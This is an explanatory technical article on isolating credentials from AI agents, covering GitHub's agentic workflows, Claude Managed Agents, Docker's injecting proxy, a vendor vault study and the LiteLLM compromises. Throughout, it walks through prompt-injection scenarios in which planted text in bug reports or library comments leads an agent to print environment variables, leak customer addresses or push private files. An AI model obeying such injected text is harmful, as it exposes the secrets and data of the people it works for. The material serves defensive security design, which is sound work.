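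Applying David C's rule of thumb for prompt injection would have caught the mistake. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's issue should not be able to read the organisation's private repositories, because the stranger cannot. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), makes the related point that the private repository was an organisational boundary that held only while every reader was a human employee.

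The practical answer for the shop is two workflows. One reads strangers' pull requests and can see only the delivery-date calculator. The other can read the shop's private code, but it takes instructions from staff and writes only to private repositories. Staff may paste a stranger's text into a request, as the phishing exercise at Anthropic showed, but the results would stay inside the company.

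### Changes since July

GitHub had said in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of whoever wrote a piece of text. Such a rule could have prevented Noma's leak by blocking private content from a public comment, whatever the model had decided. The October release includes what Rojas describes as enclaves, which should prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. It also lets a developer require human review before any job that writes, and a reviewer might well have noticed a private file in a reply to a sales note.

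InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections do not extend to direct write permissions or to custom jobs that a developer adds to the workflow. Like other ordinary Actions code, a custom job runs in a shared trust domain. If the shop adds one that passes the agent's output to a script holding the server password, the shop has to check that output itself.

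GitHub is also strengthening Actions more generally, after repeated attacks on badly configured workflows. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that the new measures will be effective only if developers adopt them. Adoption may take years, because developers have no reason to open an old workflow file that still passes its tests. A team that added an AI reviewer to such a workflow in 2025 would do well to check it soon, starting with whether the reviewer can read its own key.

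## Claude Managed Agents: keeping tokens away from the code the model writes

GitHub's design keeps the keys out of the agent's container, but the loop that runs the agent is still inside it, next to whatever code the model writes. Anthropic moved the loop out as well. With Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service, a customer defines an agent's instructions and tools, and Anthropic runs the agent, sometimes for hours. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post from April 2026, explains why the company gave up its first design.

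Suppose the shop wants an agent that fixes failing tests in its website's private code and reports progress in the staff's issue tracker. The agent needs one token for the code repository and another for the tracker. It also has to run code to check whether the tests pass.

### One container for everything

Anthropic at first put the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container. The harness could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. But the container also held credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. For the shop, an instruction to print environment variables, placed in a comment in a downloaded library, might have been enough.

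An attacker who stole the tokens could have started new sessions without the original session's restrictions and given them work. Anthropic describes this as a weakness of the design and reports no case of anyone exploiting it.

Reliability seems to have mattered at least as much in the decision to change. If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session hung, engineers had to open a shell inside the container to find out why, which in practice they could not do because the container often held a customer's data. The harness was also designed for everything Claude worked on to be in the same container, so a customer who wanted Claude to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

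### Three parts and a narrow interface

The redesigned service has three parts. The session is an append-only log of everything that happened. The harness calls Claude and sends each tool request to the right place. The sandbox is a container where Claude can run code and edit files.

The harness uses the sandbox only through `execute(name, input) → string`, which sends a tool's name and input and returns text. Code in the sandbox can put anything in that text, but it has no call for requesting a key and cannot read the harness's memory.

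Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes an outside examination of the service that April. The researchers found a program in the sandbox that appears to receive the harness's commands. When they tried to connect to it from inside the sandbox, it immediately dropped the connection.

Each part can fail without stopping the others. If a container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Since the log is outside the sandbox, a hijacked program in the sandbox cannot rewrite the record of what it did. The customer can still delete a session along with its log, so Pluto Security recommends archiving sessions instead of deleting them if anyone may need the record after an incident.

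The sandbox does contain one credential. All its outbound traffic goes through a proxy, and Pluto Security found the proxy's token in the environment variables, where any program in the sandbox could read it. The proxy rejected the token when the researchers tried it from another container, so an attacker would gain little by reusing it. But anyone who has the token can decode it and read the list of addresses the sandbox may contact, which an attacker could use to choose where to send stolen data.

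Pluto Security also confirmed that the agent can read ordinary environment variables, mounted files and its system prompt. The redesign does not protect a key that a customer puts in any of these places.

### The repository token

Anthropic handles repository tokens differently from other credentials. According to the engineering post, Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository while setting up the sandbox, then adds it to the local Git remote, the saved address Git uses to exchange changes with the server. The agent can then run ordinary `git pull` and `git push` commands without handling the token.

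An agent that never handles a token may still be able to read it. Developers often add a token to a Git remote by writing it into the URL, which Git stores as plain text in the project's configuration file. If Anthropic did this, a program in the sandbox could print the token with one command.

Other descriptions are more reassuring. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be part of Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, states that the token is never in the container. It describes a proxy on Anthropic's side that adds the token to Git's requests after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) also says that GitHub tokens are kept in a separate vault, from which a proxy fetches them on demand.

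Anthropic's current documentation doesn't establish whether a program in the sandbox could read the Git token. *Accessing GitHub* states that the token is used for cloning and pushing and that the API does not return it. According to *Cloud environment setup*, attached repositories stay available even when the sandbox may not contact any outside address. That fits a separate Git proxy, but it could also mean only that the copied files are still there. Pluto Security reported no test of the Git token.

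The proxy account is probably right about the current service, because it is more specific and the June post supports it. The April post may describe an older arrangement, or describe the current one loosely. The shop could check by using a token it is about to revoke and having the agent print Git's configuration and search the sandbox for the token's text. Finding nothing would be good evidence for the proxy account, but not proof.

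Some agent-hosting services put convenience first. LangChain's documentation, for example, describes passing the GitHub token in as `GH_TOKEN`, the variable that GitHub's command-line tool reads. This keeps the token out of the saved conversation, but a program in the sandbox can presumably read it.

A hijacked agent can still push changes with the token even if nothing in the sandbox can read it. Anthropic lets customers attach several repositories to one session. If the shop attached its private website code and its public delivery-date calculator, an injected instruction could get the agent to copy a private file into the public project and push it, with much the same result as GitLost.

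### A vault and a session token

The shop stores its issue tracker token in a vault, a collection of credentials belonging to one end user. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the API accepts a secret but never returns it. The agent's definition contains only the address of the tracker's MCP server, and the shop names the vault when it starts a session.

When Claude asks to create an issue in the tracker, the request goes to a proxy along with a token for the session. The proxy fetches from the vault the credential that matches the server's address, uses it to call the tracker and returns the result. Neither Claude nor the harness receives the tracker's token. If that token has expired, Anthropic renews it without involving the agent, provided the shop has also stored a refresh token.

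The session token is also a credential, but it should be much less useful to a thief than the tracker's own token because the tracker would not accept it. If each employee has a separate vault, a session that the shop starts with one employee's vault cannot use another employee's access to the tracker.

The vault protects credentials less well from colleagues than from the sandbox. According to *Managed Agents*, anyone with a developer role or higher in the customer's workspace can attach the workspace's vaults to a session. They cannot read the secrets, but they can start an agent that uses them. The shop should therefore guard its Anthropic API key as carefully as the credentials in its vaults.

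Vaults originally worked only with MCP servers. A developer whose command-line tool needed a key might have been tempted to paste it into the prompt, which the reference warns against. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced that vaults also support environment variables, with the sandbox receiving only a placeholder for the key.

The shop can keep its payment key from Anthropic by defining a custom tool that runs in the shop's own application. When Claude requests a refund, the session pauses until the application returns the result. But Pluto Security points out that the sandbox and vault do not protect the tool's code, so the refund function still needs its own limits.

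In the hosted version, Anthropic holds the tokens for the repository and the tracker. On 12 November 2026, in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), Anthropic announced a private beta in which customers run everything except the model themselves and keep the credentials. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, notes that Anthropic promises the proxy's protection only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", so customers should check how the agent logs in to anything else. Customers who run the sandbox also have to enforce its network limits with their own firewall.

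### Narrow permissions and faster answers

Anthropic doesn't think it is enough by itself to give each token few permissions, though this is a more obvious remedy for stolen tokens. Whoever chooses the permissions is assuming there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. For example, an agent whose token can only change code in one repository could edit a build script that another system later runs with keys that have more permissions.

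The argument is sound, but it also applies to a token that the agent can use without reading. In the build script example, hiding the token wouldn't help, because the agent can push without seeing it. So the shop still needs to keep the token's permissions narrow, and Anthropic's documentation recommends granting only the minimum. However, its current table lists GitHub's `repo` permission for copying a private repository, and that permission allows reading and writing every private repository the token's owner can access. The developer reference instead lists GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens, which the shop can restrict to reading the contents of one repository.

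Anthropic's redesign cut the median time to first token, the wait before the first piece of Claude's response, by about 60%. At the 95th percentile, which represents the slowest sessions, the wait fell by more than 90%. Isolation often makes software slower instead, as it did for Auto-GPT when it started a new container for each piece of code.

In the old design, every session had to start a container and copy the repository before Claude could begin, even if Claude never ran any code. Now the harness can call Claude immediately and start the container only when it is needed. The improvement comes from this delay, not from hiding the tokens. The shop's repair agent may benefit less than a chatbot would because, according to the developer reference, session creation waits until every attached repository is in place. The figures measure the wait for the first response, not the time to finish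 a task.

### Why one shared sandbox is not enough

*Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) ranks the ways teams arrange an agent's parts. Ubl and Arora work for Vercel, a web hosting company that sells the kind of sandbox they recommend. In the table, an injection proxy is a program outside the agent's environment that adds credentials to outgoing requests.

| Arrangement | Can model-written code read the keys? | Can it use them? |
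|---|---|---|
| No boundaries | Yes | Yes |
| Injection proxy, no sandbox | Not the ones the proxy adds | Yes, while it runs |
| Harness and code in one sandbox | Yes, unless a proxy adds them | Yes |
| Harness and code on separate machines | No | No |
| Separate machines and an injection proxy | No | Yes, the ones the proxy adds, while it runs |

Ubl and Arora consider the arrangement without boundaries to be the default today. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes it in agents such as OpenClaw, where every stage runs with all the rights of the user who started the program.

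Putting the whole agent in a sandbox protects the company's other systems, but it leaves the harness's own keys, such as one for calling the model provider, inside with the untrusted code. A sandbox controls what crosses its boundary, so it doesn't separate the two. Anthropic's first design had this weakness. Adding a proxy would stop the code from reading the keys, but the code could still make requests with them.

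Managed Agents now belongs in the last row, which Ubl and Arora call the strongest arrangement. That is debatable, because code on a separate machine without a proxy is safer, since it cannot use the keys at all. The proxy is worth adding when model-written code must call a service that requires a login. The shop's delivery-time tool calls no such service, so it should run without a proxy.

Ubl and Arora also call the separation a straightforward change, since agents already make tool calls through a layer that can send the work elsewhere. That may be true for a new agent, but Anthropic also had to move the session log and change the harness so that it no longer depended on having its files next to it.

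The case against a shared sandbox applies whichever company's sandbox a team buys, although Vercel has a commercial interest in this advice. Its sandbox also works with Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

The advice about tools also suggests how to limit the shop's support assistant to one customer's orders. The shop's application can set the customer number for the lookup tool based on who has logged in. The tool should not accept the number from the model, because an injected instruction could change it.

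### Older programs that separate their privileges

Programmers divided software this way long before language models. The OpenSSH server, which accepts remote logins, has used privilege separation since 2002. One process, with very few rights, handles the data that a stranger sends before logging in. A smaller process holds the server's private key and checks passwords. The exposed process can request certain operations, such as signing, but cannot read the key. An attacker who finds a bug in the exposed process still has to get past the smaller one.

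Key agents such as ssh-agent do something similar for a user's own login keys, signing on request without revealing the key. Docker's *Credentials* describes how Docker sandboxes can use a key agent on the developer's computer, so that programs in the sandbox cannot copy the private key. A hijacked program could still request signatures for as long as it is connected to the agent.

This doesn't work for bearer tokens, because the service must receive the token itself. In Managed Agents, the proxy sends it.

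The comparison with OpenSSH is also limited because an agent's requests are much more varied. OpenSSH's exposed process can make only a few fixed requests, and the process with the key can check whether each is appropriate at that point in the login. With an agent, a harmful request may look just like a legitimate one. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) connects this to a problem Hardy described in 1988, in which a program holds authority from two parties and cannot keep the two sources of authority separate. For a coding agent, one party is the person who installed it and the other is whoever wrote the text it last retrieved.

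### What passes from one tool call to the next

Anthropic's redesign separates the machines, but Claude still works from one context. *ContextLeak* (2026) explains that the model uses that context to choose both the next tool and the data to send to that tool.

Suppose the repair agent opens a test file containing real customers' addresses, then reads a bug report in which an outsider has written an instruction to add the file's contents to the next comment. If Claude follows the instruction, it sends the addresses to the tracker through a permitted tool, and the proxy supplies the credential as designed.

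*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an operating system, where two programs that run one after the other share only what somebody explicitly passes between them. In the four agents studied, OpenClaw and three similar ones, successive tools shared one context, and the researchers found no deliberate attempt to isolate the tools from one another.

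They also attacked the four agents, trying each attack up to three times. One of the four, NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw in a container and keeps credentials out of the agent's direct reach. It blocked the attempts to list environment variables and harvest credentials, but one user could still extract another user's data, and one skill could read another skill's private log.

Those two attacks crossed between users or between skills, so they are not direct evidence about successive calls in one conversation. Pirch and colleagues did not test hosted services either. Managed Agents gives each session its own sandbox and shares no files between sandboxes. If the shop starts a separate session for each user, this should prevent many leaks between users, but context is still shared within a session.

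Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own limited context, with explicit inputs and outputs. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a somewhat similar system, in which a short-lived worker agent, rather than the main agent, reads the text that a tool returns. The worker also receives a brief record of the tool calls so far and a description of the answer that the main agent expects, but not the conversation or the user's request. It returns a structured object, which the main agent accepts only if it is valid JSON.

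In the shop's case, the worker would read the outsider's bug report without having seen the test file, so it would have no addresses to reveal. But the check for valid JSON does not cover what the fields contain, so an attacker might still get the worker to return a false value, or to copy the instruction into a field that the main agent then reads.

A developer could probably build something similar on Anthropic's design, because the harness can change events from the log before Claude receives them. Anthropic describes this feature as a way to manage long conversations, not as a security measure. But filtering would remove detail the agent sometimes needs. An agent repairing a test usually needs the exact error message, and a worker's short summary could leave out the line that explains the failure.

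## Proxies that add the credential after the request has left the agent

Managed Agents keeps its customers' tokens in a vault on Anthropic's servers. A developer who runs an agent on their own computer can get much the same separation with a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and adds credentials to the agent's requests. The code in the sandbox makes an ordinary web request and needs no special handling for the proxy. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolated environments on a developer's machine, includes such a proxy, and Docker's *Manage credentials* sets out its rules.

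### From placeholder to real token

Suppose one of the shop's developers wants a coding agent to read bug reports on GitHub. The developer gives the GitHub token to Docker once, outside the sandbox, and Docker saves it in the operating system's password store. The sandbox gets only a worthless placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`. Some programs won't start without a key in the usual environment variable, and the placeholder meets that requirement.

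A request to GitHub then goes through these steps:

1. A program in the sandbox writes a request to `api.github.com`. It puts the placeholder in the authentication header, the line of a web request that proves who is calling.
2. The proxy intercepts the request.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the sandbox's network rules and stops the request if they forbid it.
4. It looks for the destination in its list of services. For GitHub, Docker's list has six domains.
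5. If it finds a match, it opens the encrypted connection with a certificate that the sandbox trusts, fetches the real token and overwrites the header.
6. It encrypts the request again, sends it to GitHub and passes the answer back to the sandbox.

The fifth step takes some setting up because nearly all web services use HTTPS, which encrypts a request all the way from the program to the service. An ordinary proxy can see where the request is going but cannot read or change the header. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains the usual solution, which is to install the proxy's own certificate authority in the sandbox. A certificate authority issues certificates that confirm a website's identity, and programs accept certificates from the authorities on their trusted list. The proxy can then pose as GitHub to the program, decrypt the request, change it, and send it to the real GitHub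 over a second encrypted connection.

This means the proxy can read everything the agent exchanges with the service. Somebody also has to maintain the certificates, and some programs ignore the settings that normally direct traffic to a proxy. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js's built-in `fetch` function, which ignores them by default. A program that bypasses the proxy has only the placeholder, so it fails to log in and doesn't leak the key, but it also escapes the proxy's network rules unless a firewall blocks every other way out. LangChain avoids this problem in its hosted sandboxes by controlling the network itself, according to *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026).

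Now suppose that one of the bug reports contains an injected instruction to send the GitHub token to `collector.example`, and the agent obeys.

| Stage | Request to `api.github.com` | Request to `collector.example` |
|---|---|---|
| Program in the sandbox | Sends the placeholder | Sends the same placeholder |
| Network rules | Allow the address | Block it, if the developer has allowed only the addresses the agent needs |
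| List of services | Matches GitHub | Has no match, if the network rules let the request through |
| Header | The proxy writes in the real token | The proxy leaves the placeholder |
| Destination | Receives a valid request | Receives nothing, or the word `proxy-managed` |

Even without network rules, the attacker would not get the token. The rules protect everything else the agent could send, such as the project's files.

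The list of services is the part to guard, because whoever writes it decides where the key goes. Docker lets other people publish kits, which configure a sandbox for a particular agent, and a malicious kit could name its author's server as a destination for the GitHub token. Docker therefore asks the user to approve the credentials that a third-party kit requests and the domains that may receive them. In an automated job, where nobody can give approval, the sandbox starts without the credential. The proxy adds credentials only to HTTPS requests.

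### Why the model's behaviour stops mattering

This protects the key in a fundamentally different way from a model's tendency to refuse, and a short argument from information theory makes the difference exact. Let *K* be the key, *V* everything the agent observes during its run (including its instructions, the files and environment variables in the sandbox, and replies from services), and *O* everything it outputs, including its requests. The mutual information *I*(*K*;*O*) is the number of bits by which learning *O* reduces uncertainty about *K*. If it is zero, *O* does not help anyone guess the key.

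The agent can work out its output only from what it has observed, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with the key. It follows that

*I*(*K*;*O*) ≤ *I*(*K*;*V*)

The output cannot contain more information about the key than the agent's observations did. This is the data processing inequality. If *V* does not depend on *K*, the right-hand side is zero, and since mutual information is never negative, the left-hand side is zero too.

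*V* depends on the token's account and rights, because they affect GitHub's replies, but not on the secret part of the token, which is a string of random characters. If GitHub had issued a different string for the same account with the same rights, the agent would have seen exactly the same replies.

An attacker therefore gains nothing from repeated attempts, whether the model is careful, easily fooled or working for the attacker. The inequality also covers partial leaks. Suppose an error message quotes the last four characters of a 40-character key, and each character is chosen at random from 64 possibilities. Each character carries 6 bits, so the agent has learned 24 of the key's 240 bits, and its output can reveal no more than those 24.

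The mathematics is secure, so an attacker has to look for a way to make *V* depend on *K*.

### How the key can come back

The proxy adds the key only after a request has left the sandbox, but the service's reply can bring the key back in. Some services repeat a request's headers in their replies, typically in error messages meant to help programmers. Because the proxy has already replaced the placeholder, such a message contains the real key.

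Docker checks for this in custom secrets, an experimental option for services that its standard lists don't cover. The proxy searches the reply for the key it inserted, both as plain text and in three common encodings, including Base64, and masks any copy it finds. But Docker warns that the filter does not inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for live connections, and can miss a key that a service has split across separate fields. The proxy also blocks partial replies, presumably because a key split between two of them would get past the search.

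It also matters where in the request the proxy substitutes the key. In an earlier edition of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder wherever it appeared in a request to an approved address. If that address belonged to a site where users can post text, a hijacked agent could have posted the placeholder as a comment. The proxy would have replaced it with the real key, and the agent could then have read the key in the comment. Docker now replaces the placeholder only in particular headers. This prevents the leak but makes the option useless for services that expect the key in the body of the request, even though the earlier edition had given such services as a reason to use it.

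Login replies are harder to filter because they contain credentials by design. When a program logs in through OAuth, the service returns new tokens. Docker's proxy normally keeps these and gives the sandbox placeholders, but setting `passthrough: true` in a kit sends the real tokens into the sandbox. Docker acknowledges that this reduces isolation. The option exists for agents that need to handle the tokens themselves, or whose developers think they do.

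Many services also have a call that creates a new API key. An agent with permission to make that call receives a working key in an ordinary reply. A filter that looks for the old key will not detect the new one, and the inequality still holds because the agent has learned nothing about *K*. The shop can prevent this by using a token without permission to create keys.

A proxy's logs can also expose a key, because the proxy handles the real one and may log it. LiteLLM is a library, but companies also run it as a gateway, a central server that holds the keys for several model providers and passes requests on to them. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that the gateway had been writing some authentication headers, in plain text, into its spending logs and performance traces. This happened when a customer had added a custom check that returned the whole request. Only people with access to the logs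 could see the keys, but if the shop gave its agent a tool for searching the logs, perhaps to investigate failed requests, the agent could see them too.

Instead of storing a token, a developer can give Docker a command that fetches it when needed, and Docker runs that command outside the sandbox. If the command uses a script in the project folder, and the agent can edit that folder, the agent could rewrite the script. The agent's code would then run on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. In its documentation, Docker tells users to keep such scripts, and everything they load, out of folders the sandbox can write to.

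### Sixteen probes of one company's vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system of this kind keeps the key out of view. The system was Corvic Security Vault, made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in a Corvic sandbox receives only the name of a connector, a stored record for one outside service. The vault adds the credential to requests sent to that service's address.

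The researchers set out four properties that the vault should have:

- Code in the sandbox cannot read the credential.
- The credential goes only to the connector's own address.
- The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own. Cloud platforms often give credentials to any program that asks from the right machine, which would let an agent go around the vault.
- Administrators manage every connector in one place, where they can see its status but not its secret.

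Two experiments on 27 September 2026 used connectors, one for GitHub and the other for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The expected result of each probe was written down in advance. As a positive control, a call to GitHub had to succeed. As negative controls, three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, had to receive no authentication header, and OpenAI's service had to return an error saying that the login was missing. Without the positive control, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed every test for leaks.

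The GitHub call worked although the code held no credential. The researchers found none in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually save credentials. The echo services received no key, and requests for cloud credentials got no answer within six seconds. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

The FRED connector, however, did not work. The vault put the key in a header, but FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address, so the service returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but Kenney and colleagues conclude that storing keys centrally does not guarantee that each one is set up correctly. A developer who hit this error might well give up and paste the key into the code.

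They scored the connectors' functionality and security separately, yet the 16 passes include the successful GitHub call and apparently not the failed FRED call. The failure also weakens the other results from that experiment, because finding no FRED key elsewhere is less informative if the vault never successfully authenticated a FRED request. None of the reported results concerns the fourth property.

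Sixteen probes of one product, run once by its makers, cannot show how often such systems fail, and Kenney and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The gaps in coverage matter more than the number of probes. The researchers used echo services to test whether the vault would send a key to the wrong address. They did not test what happens when a legitimate service sends the key back or redirects the program to another address, or whether the sandbox could capture OAuth tokens when they are renewed. An attacker would probably start with these untested cases. The experiments are decent evidence that the vault works as designed under ordinary use, but they provide little evidence of how well it would withstand an attack.

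### Having a key and being able to use it

Loganathan writes that an agent needs "the effect of the credential" rather than possession of it. The benefit of separating the two depends on what an attacker can do with each.

Suppose the shop's delivery company issues an API key that works for 90 days, and an attacker steals it on the first day. The attacker can use it from any machine for anything the key permits, or sell it. The shop's network rules don't apply, and the shop may not notice until the delivery company sends a bill. If the key instead stays behind a proxy and the attacker hijacks an agent during a 20-minute session, the attacker has to work through the agent, can reach only the addresses and calls that the proxy allows, and loses access when the session ends. The shop can end the attack by stopping the sandbox, without replacing the key. If the proxy logs each request, the shop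 can also see what the attacker did.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload of October's malicious LiteLLM release, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. An attacker who could only send requests through the victims' own proxies could not have collected the credentials and tried them later.

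But a hijacked agent could cancel every open delivery or download every customer's address in far less than 20 minutes, and the log would only record the damage. The comparison also assumes that the proxy keeps a log. In May 2026, Loganathan still listed network logging as a possible addition to LangChain's proxy, so a buyer should check whether it is available.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Hardy described a compiler that had authority from two parties and destroyed a company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler had no way to detect that it was using its own permission to carry out the user's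 request. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem.

An injecting proxy acts as a deputy for everything in the sandbox. It adds the GitHub token to any request that matches its rules, whether the request resulted from the developer's task or from a stranger's bug report.

Kenney and colleagues' assessment of their own product reflects the problem. They rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. The rating fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 20 to 4 for a credential found in the sandbox, and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection. For an over-privileged connector, one whose token can do more than the task requires, it fell only from 20 to 15, a drop of one point on one of the two scales. As they explain, the vault does not change what the service lets the token do, so a token that can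 delete a repository can still do so when the vault presents it.

The researchers estimated these numbers rather than measuring them, and it is hard to say why they chose 15 and not 16 or 20. Still, a company has little reason to understate what its product achieves, so the small drop is more believable than the large ones.

Hardy's solution was to have each request carry the authority of whoever made it, so that the deputy never has to choose between two sets of permissions. Kenney and colleagues similarly recommend using each person's own OAuth token instead of a shared administrator's token. The shop's order system could then on its own refuse an injected request for another customer's order. This does not help when the user has broad access and the injected text comes from someone else. For example, a developer's agent that reads a stranger's bug report still has the developer's access.

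### Narrow scopes, short lives and single approvals

Since the proxy cannot distinguish a good request from a bad one, the shop has to limit what any request can do. The proxy can enforce some of these limits itself. Loganathan gives the example of a rule that adds a GitHub token only to requests whose path begins with `/repos/` or is `/user`. This rule covers only part of GitHub, but it allows more than it appears to. GitHub uses the same path to read a repository and to delete it, and only the request's method, GET or DELETE, differs. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend checking the method as well as the host and path, along with the user's entitlement and the form of the data. A rule about paths restricts almost nothing in GitHub's other interface, GraphQL, because every operation goes to one path and the instruction is in the body.

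A narrow scope on the token is more dependable, because the service enforces it whichever route the request takes. If the agent only reads bug reports, a token that can read issues in one repository is enough. But somebody has to predict what the agent will need. If the scope is too narrow, the agent fails halfway through a job, and the quickest fix is to issue a broader token, which tends to stay in use.

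Short-lived tokens can limit the harm if a token leaks, for example through a log or an echoed header, because it may have expired by the time anyone finds it. They make little difference to an attacker who is using the token through the proxy, since the proxy will obtain a fresh one. LangChain's proxy can request a token from a customer's own server the first time a sandbox contacts a service. It keeps the token for a set period and then requests another. If the server gives no valid answer, the proxy rejects the sandbox's request. In the version that Loganathan describes, the server receives only the host and port that the sandbox is trying to reach, so it can fit the token to the service but not to the action.

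The shop can require a person to approve each action that cannot be undone. Kenney and colleagues' list includes transfers, deletions, publishing outside the company, bulk exports and changes of privilege. The approver should see the request itself, with the real amount and recipient, not the agent's description of it. The approval should cover only that request. If an employee approves "refunds" for the rest of the session, that approval also covers a refund prompted by an instruction that arrives ten minutes later. To keep the number of approvals manageable, the shop might require them only for refunds above £100 and rely on the limits in the refund function for smaller ones.

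An approval rule also needs protection against being weakened or switched off. LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account locked to a device in the company's office. In the week of the October attack, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang says the stricter rule might not have helped, because the attacker also had the organisation owner's token and could have switched the rule off.

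### Many keys in one place

A proxy that serves many agents is an obvious target because it holds all their keys. An attacker who breaks into it may get all of them, whereas breaking into one sandbox yields only placeholders. LiteLLM's history in 2026 is a good test of this objection, especially since Anthropic's guide lists it among the proxies developers could use to inject credentials.

Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, seven months before the October release. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, traces them to an API token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions carried malware in the file that runs the gateway, and it collected environment variables, cloud credentials, remote login keys and database passwords.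 LiteLLM estimates that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* estimates about three hours. The longer estimate is safer for anyone checking whether they installed either version.

The March attack is weaker evidence against central proxies than it first appears. It did not affect companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image pinned its components to specific versions and did not install the malicious package. The victims had installed the library directly, and they lost whatever keys were on the machine. Many may not have been running a gateway.

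October's attack fits the objection better. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the stolen provider keys came from the gateway's database. The official images were infected too, including `latest` and `main-stable`, which many installations fetch automatically. The attack began at another store of credentials, an experimental platform on which agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and had unrestricted scope. The master key that leaked in May was the platform's. The company noticed the leak, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to get into the platform and took the token. A token limited to proposing changes would have let the attacker do much less.

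Gateways are also often misconfigured. Researchers at the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). The rate for all gateways is probably lower, because the scan left out those on private networks, whose owners have presumably been more careful.

The keys have to be stored somewhere, and Anthropic counts it as an advantage that a proxy keeps them in one secure place instead of distributing them to every agent. Whether that is right depends on how the risks compare. Suppose a company runs 50 sandboxes, each with its own key and a 2% chance per year of a break-in. It would lose one key a year on average. If it moves all 50 keys to a proxy with a 0.5% chance per year of a break-in, the average loss falls to a quarter of a key a year, but a single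 break-in exposes all 50. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the proxy is harder to break into than a sandbox. A company that could survive losing one key but not fifty might reasonably prefer to keep the keys in separate sandboxes.

Like GitHub's tool gateway, a proxy should be easier to secure than an agent, especially if the proxy is small. LiteLLM's gateway has a database, a web interface, spending reports and a feature that runs customers' own code. Wiz found that a logged-in attacker could use the code-running feature to take over the whole server. A program that only matches addresses and writes headers has far fewer places for such a flaw.

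Placeholders would also have protected many of the people who installed the malicious releases. If they had run LiteLLM in a sandbox with an injecting proxy outside it, the malware would have searched the environment variables and found the placeholder `proxy-managed` instead of the real credential. It could still have taken passwords from any files the sandbox could read.

The objection has little force against Docker's proxy when a developer runs it on their own laptop, because it serves one person and uses keys that were already there. It is serious for a company-wide gateway, but the company can reduce the risk while keeping the gateway. It can pin software versions, wait some days before updating, keep the gateway off the public internet, and run separate proxies for separate trust domains. It can also eliminate some long-lived keys. Telnyx, a communications company whose Python package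 the same attackers had compromised in March, later switched to a publishing method that needs no permanent credential, according to the security company Akamai.

The shop could keep its coding agents' keys in one proxy but leave out the payment key. The refund function already keeps that key away from the model, so adding it to the proxy would only make the proxy a more attractive target for thieves.

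## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine without credentials, and a leak through an approved address

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that Anthropic released in its desktop app in January 2026. A user chooses a folder and asks Claude to work with the files in it, such as by sorting them or drafting a report. Claude does much of this by writing and running code on a computer that also holds the user's passwords and private documents, so Anthropic ran the code in a virtual machine that contained none of the user's credentials. Two days after the release, a security company showed that an attacker could still get files out without stealing a credential.

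Suppose the shop's bookkeeper connects a folder of supplier invoices and asks Cowork for a table of what the shop owes.

### Why the bookkeeper doesn't approve commands

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably harmless. Anthropic later added a sandbox in which Claude Code could work largely without asking, which cut the number of requests by 84%.

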